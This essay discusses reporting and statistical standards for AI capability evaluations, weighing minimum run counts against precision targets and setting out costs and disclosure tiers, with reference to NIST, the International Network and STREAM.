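In the United States, NIST's documents are voluntary and at different stages. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, an initial public draft. The International Network's July 2026 guidance still refers to that draft. AI 800-3, the report that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, came out in February 2026, and NIST lists it as finished. In August 2026, CAISI asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, both from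 organisations that run evaluations and from people who use the reports, such as business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

The International Network's own guidance is more specific about repetition. It advises evaluators to:

- run several trials of each item, and document the number chosen;
- start with a small trial to catch mistakes before spending the full budget;
- use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items;
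- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals;
- keep full logs, together with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code.

The document leaves the number of trials to the evaluator, who should balance it against the budget. Evaluations of agents are formally outside its scope, although the network says many of its practices apply to them. This limits the document's authority over agent evaluations, where repetition matters most because runs are long, expensive and variable.

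STREAM has the clearest rules on reporting. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. To meet the minimum standard on uncertainty, a report must give a measure such as a confidence interval or standard error, and to earn full credit it must also state the number of runs. STREAM doesn't require a particular number of runs, because it grades the quality of the report, not the evaluation. A developer that ran each task once and said so clearly could do well on this criterion.

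The number of runs should perhaps be part of the minimum, as one of STREAM's illustrations shows. The same made-up score, 47.3% with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, appears once with ten runs and once with five. If the interval comes from the variation between runs, it can't be right for both. With the example's standard deviation of 8.2 points, the t interval would be 41% to 53% for ten runs and 37% to 57% for five. A reader who knows the number of runs and the method can catch such an error.

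The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. An extension would need to add some reporting items for agents, such as the token budget for each run and the number of runs lost to faults. It would also have to deal with evaluations that consist of one or two cyber ranges instead of hundreds of questions.

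### A minimum count or a required precision?

Neither STREAM nor the International Network's guidance sets a minimum number of runs, and there is a case for adding one. A rule such as "at least ten runs per task" is easy to follow and check. It leaves evaluators less room to stop when they like the result, and it gives different teams' results similar precision. Repeated runs also reveal faults, since a task with a broken file may work often enough to look fine in a single run.

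But evaluators may not need ten runs to show that an agent can do a task, since one genuine success is enough. Ten failures, however, are almost no evidence that the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time. A ten-run minimum may also lead evaluators who used to do 15 runs to stop at 10. And it doesn't address the number of tasks, which is often the larger source of uncertainty.

The alternative is to require a certain precision and let the evaluator work out the number of runs. For the 95% interval to extend no more than about 10 percentage points either way, an evaluator needs roughly 35 runs if the success rate is 10%, 81 if it is 30% and 96 if it is 50%. A negative claim would require an upper bound below the rate that counts as dangerous. The number of runs then depends on the strength of the claim, and a developer that can't do enough of them can still publish a weaker claim.

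A precision rule can let evaluators stop too early if it uses the wrong formula. Suppose a standard lets them stop once the textbook standard error falls below 5 percentage points. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 59% chance of failing its first five runs. The textbook standard error would then be zero, so the evaluator could stop. A standard would therefore have to specify how to calculate the standard error as well as how small it must be.

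A required precision seems a better basis for a standard than a required number of runs, because the right number depends so much on the claim. A small minimum number of runs is still worth having, mainly to expose faults and to give every task some estimate of run-to-run variation. Precision covers only random error, though, so an evaluator could meet any target even if the agent's capabilities were badly elicited.

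Developers of frontier models can afford repeated runs, at least on capture-the-flag tasks. At AISI's average of about $10 per run with a budget of 50 million tokens, five runs of each of its 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, and ten runs would cost $7,100. Twenty-nine runs of each, enough to rule out a 10% success rate on any task the agent never solves, would cost about $21,000. Doing the same for a 1% rate would take 299 runs of each task and cost about $212,000, so evaluators would probably do this only for the few tasks where a success would matter most.

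Outside evaluators have smaller budgets, and the International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Time may limit these evaluators more than money. Developers often produce model reports on what McCaslin and colleagues call aggressive commercial schedules, and a team with a few days of access can't spread its runs over several weeks. A standard could address this by making the developer responsible for precision and letting outside teams check a sample of the tasks.

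Reporting runs an evaluator has already done takes almost no extra work, so any objection to it must be about secrecy. Some details of a dangerous-capability evaluation could help an attacker, and even the news that a model is good at something may attract people who would misuse it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers, sorts the contents of biological safety evaluations into three tiers. Methods of analysis, high-level findings and study limitations can usually be public. Full threat models and detailed methods go to trusted networks, and private datasets and specific weaknesses of the model stay private.

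Run counts, intervals and stopping rules belong in the public tier. Once a developer has announced that a model completed an attack, an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of attempts. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give details that must stay secret to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. They acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow full replication when the model, the scaffold or the tasks are private. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that showing more details to a wider group of reviewers would also help experts improve the methods.

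The Frontier Model Forum notes that the right tier for some items may depend on the results. That is sensible for any single evaluation, but if alarming results tend to go to a private tier and reassuring ones to the public tier, the public record will make models look safer than they are. A developer can limit this bias by publishing a list of every evaluation it ran, with the number of runs in each, and marking those whose results it withheld.
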